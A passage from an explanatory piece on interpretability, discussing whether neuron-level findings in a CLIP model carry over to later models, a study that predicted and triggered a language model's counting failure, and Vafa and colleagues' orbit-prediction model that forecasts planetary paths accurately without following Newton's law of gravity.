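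According to The Decoder, the team studied the second-smallest of the CLIP versions that use one type of architecture. We cannot tell from that version's neurons whether a later image model makes the same mistakes. A model could avoid them by representing words and objects separately, or by having later layers ignore a word when it conflicts with the rest of the picture. Researchers would have to look for such neurons in the later model and make a new prediction.

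Researchers have since predicted a language model's mistakes in a similar way. Li and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gurnee and others examined how a model handles a counting task. Gurnee's team inspected the model's attention patterns, proposed a specific way it could fail, and constructed a "visual illusion" that made it fail that way.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

People sometimes say that a network represents something only because it performs well. For example, they might say that a model represents gravity because it accurately predicts where planets will go. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this inference in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a model on planetary orbits, then gave it a small amount of data from a related task, predicting the force on a planet.

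By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses M and m at a distance r is

F = GMm / r²

where G is a constant. Doubling the distance therefore cuts the force to a quarter. A model that already used this law to predict orbits should need only a few examples to predict forces in new cases. This one predicted orbits very well, but its forces did not follow Newton's law. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit its predictions, they got a nonsensical one.

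One can predict an orbit without knowing about forces. If a planet moves at a steady speed around a circle and goes from 10° to 14° in a day, it will be at 18° the next day. Predicting an elliptical orbit takes more complicated geometry, but still no knowledge of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) illustrates this with the difference between Kepler, who described the shapes of orbits, and Newton, who explained them. It notes that the failure persisted in a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on as many as 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of data is not an obvious explanation.

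The force test examines internal states only indirectly, so a model might have a state for gravity and still predict the wrong forces because the extra training failed to use it. However, Vafa and colleagues found that models that do better on such tests also do better when trained further on tasks that depend on the same laws. Researchers could decode the board from Othello-GPT's internal states and edit it, but the only evidence that the orbit model represents gravity is its accurate orbits. Someone who relied on that evidence would have wrongly expected the model to predict the correct forces.

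We can know that the model does not apply Newton's law without knowing what it does represent. A description like "continues the ellipse" fits the model's orbits, but it doesn't cover forces, so it can't explain why the model predicted those particular wrong forces. A better attribution would have to account for both the orbits and the forces.
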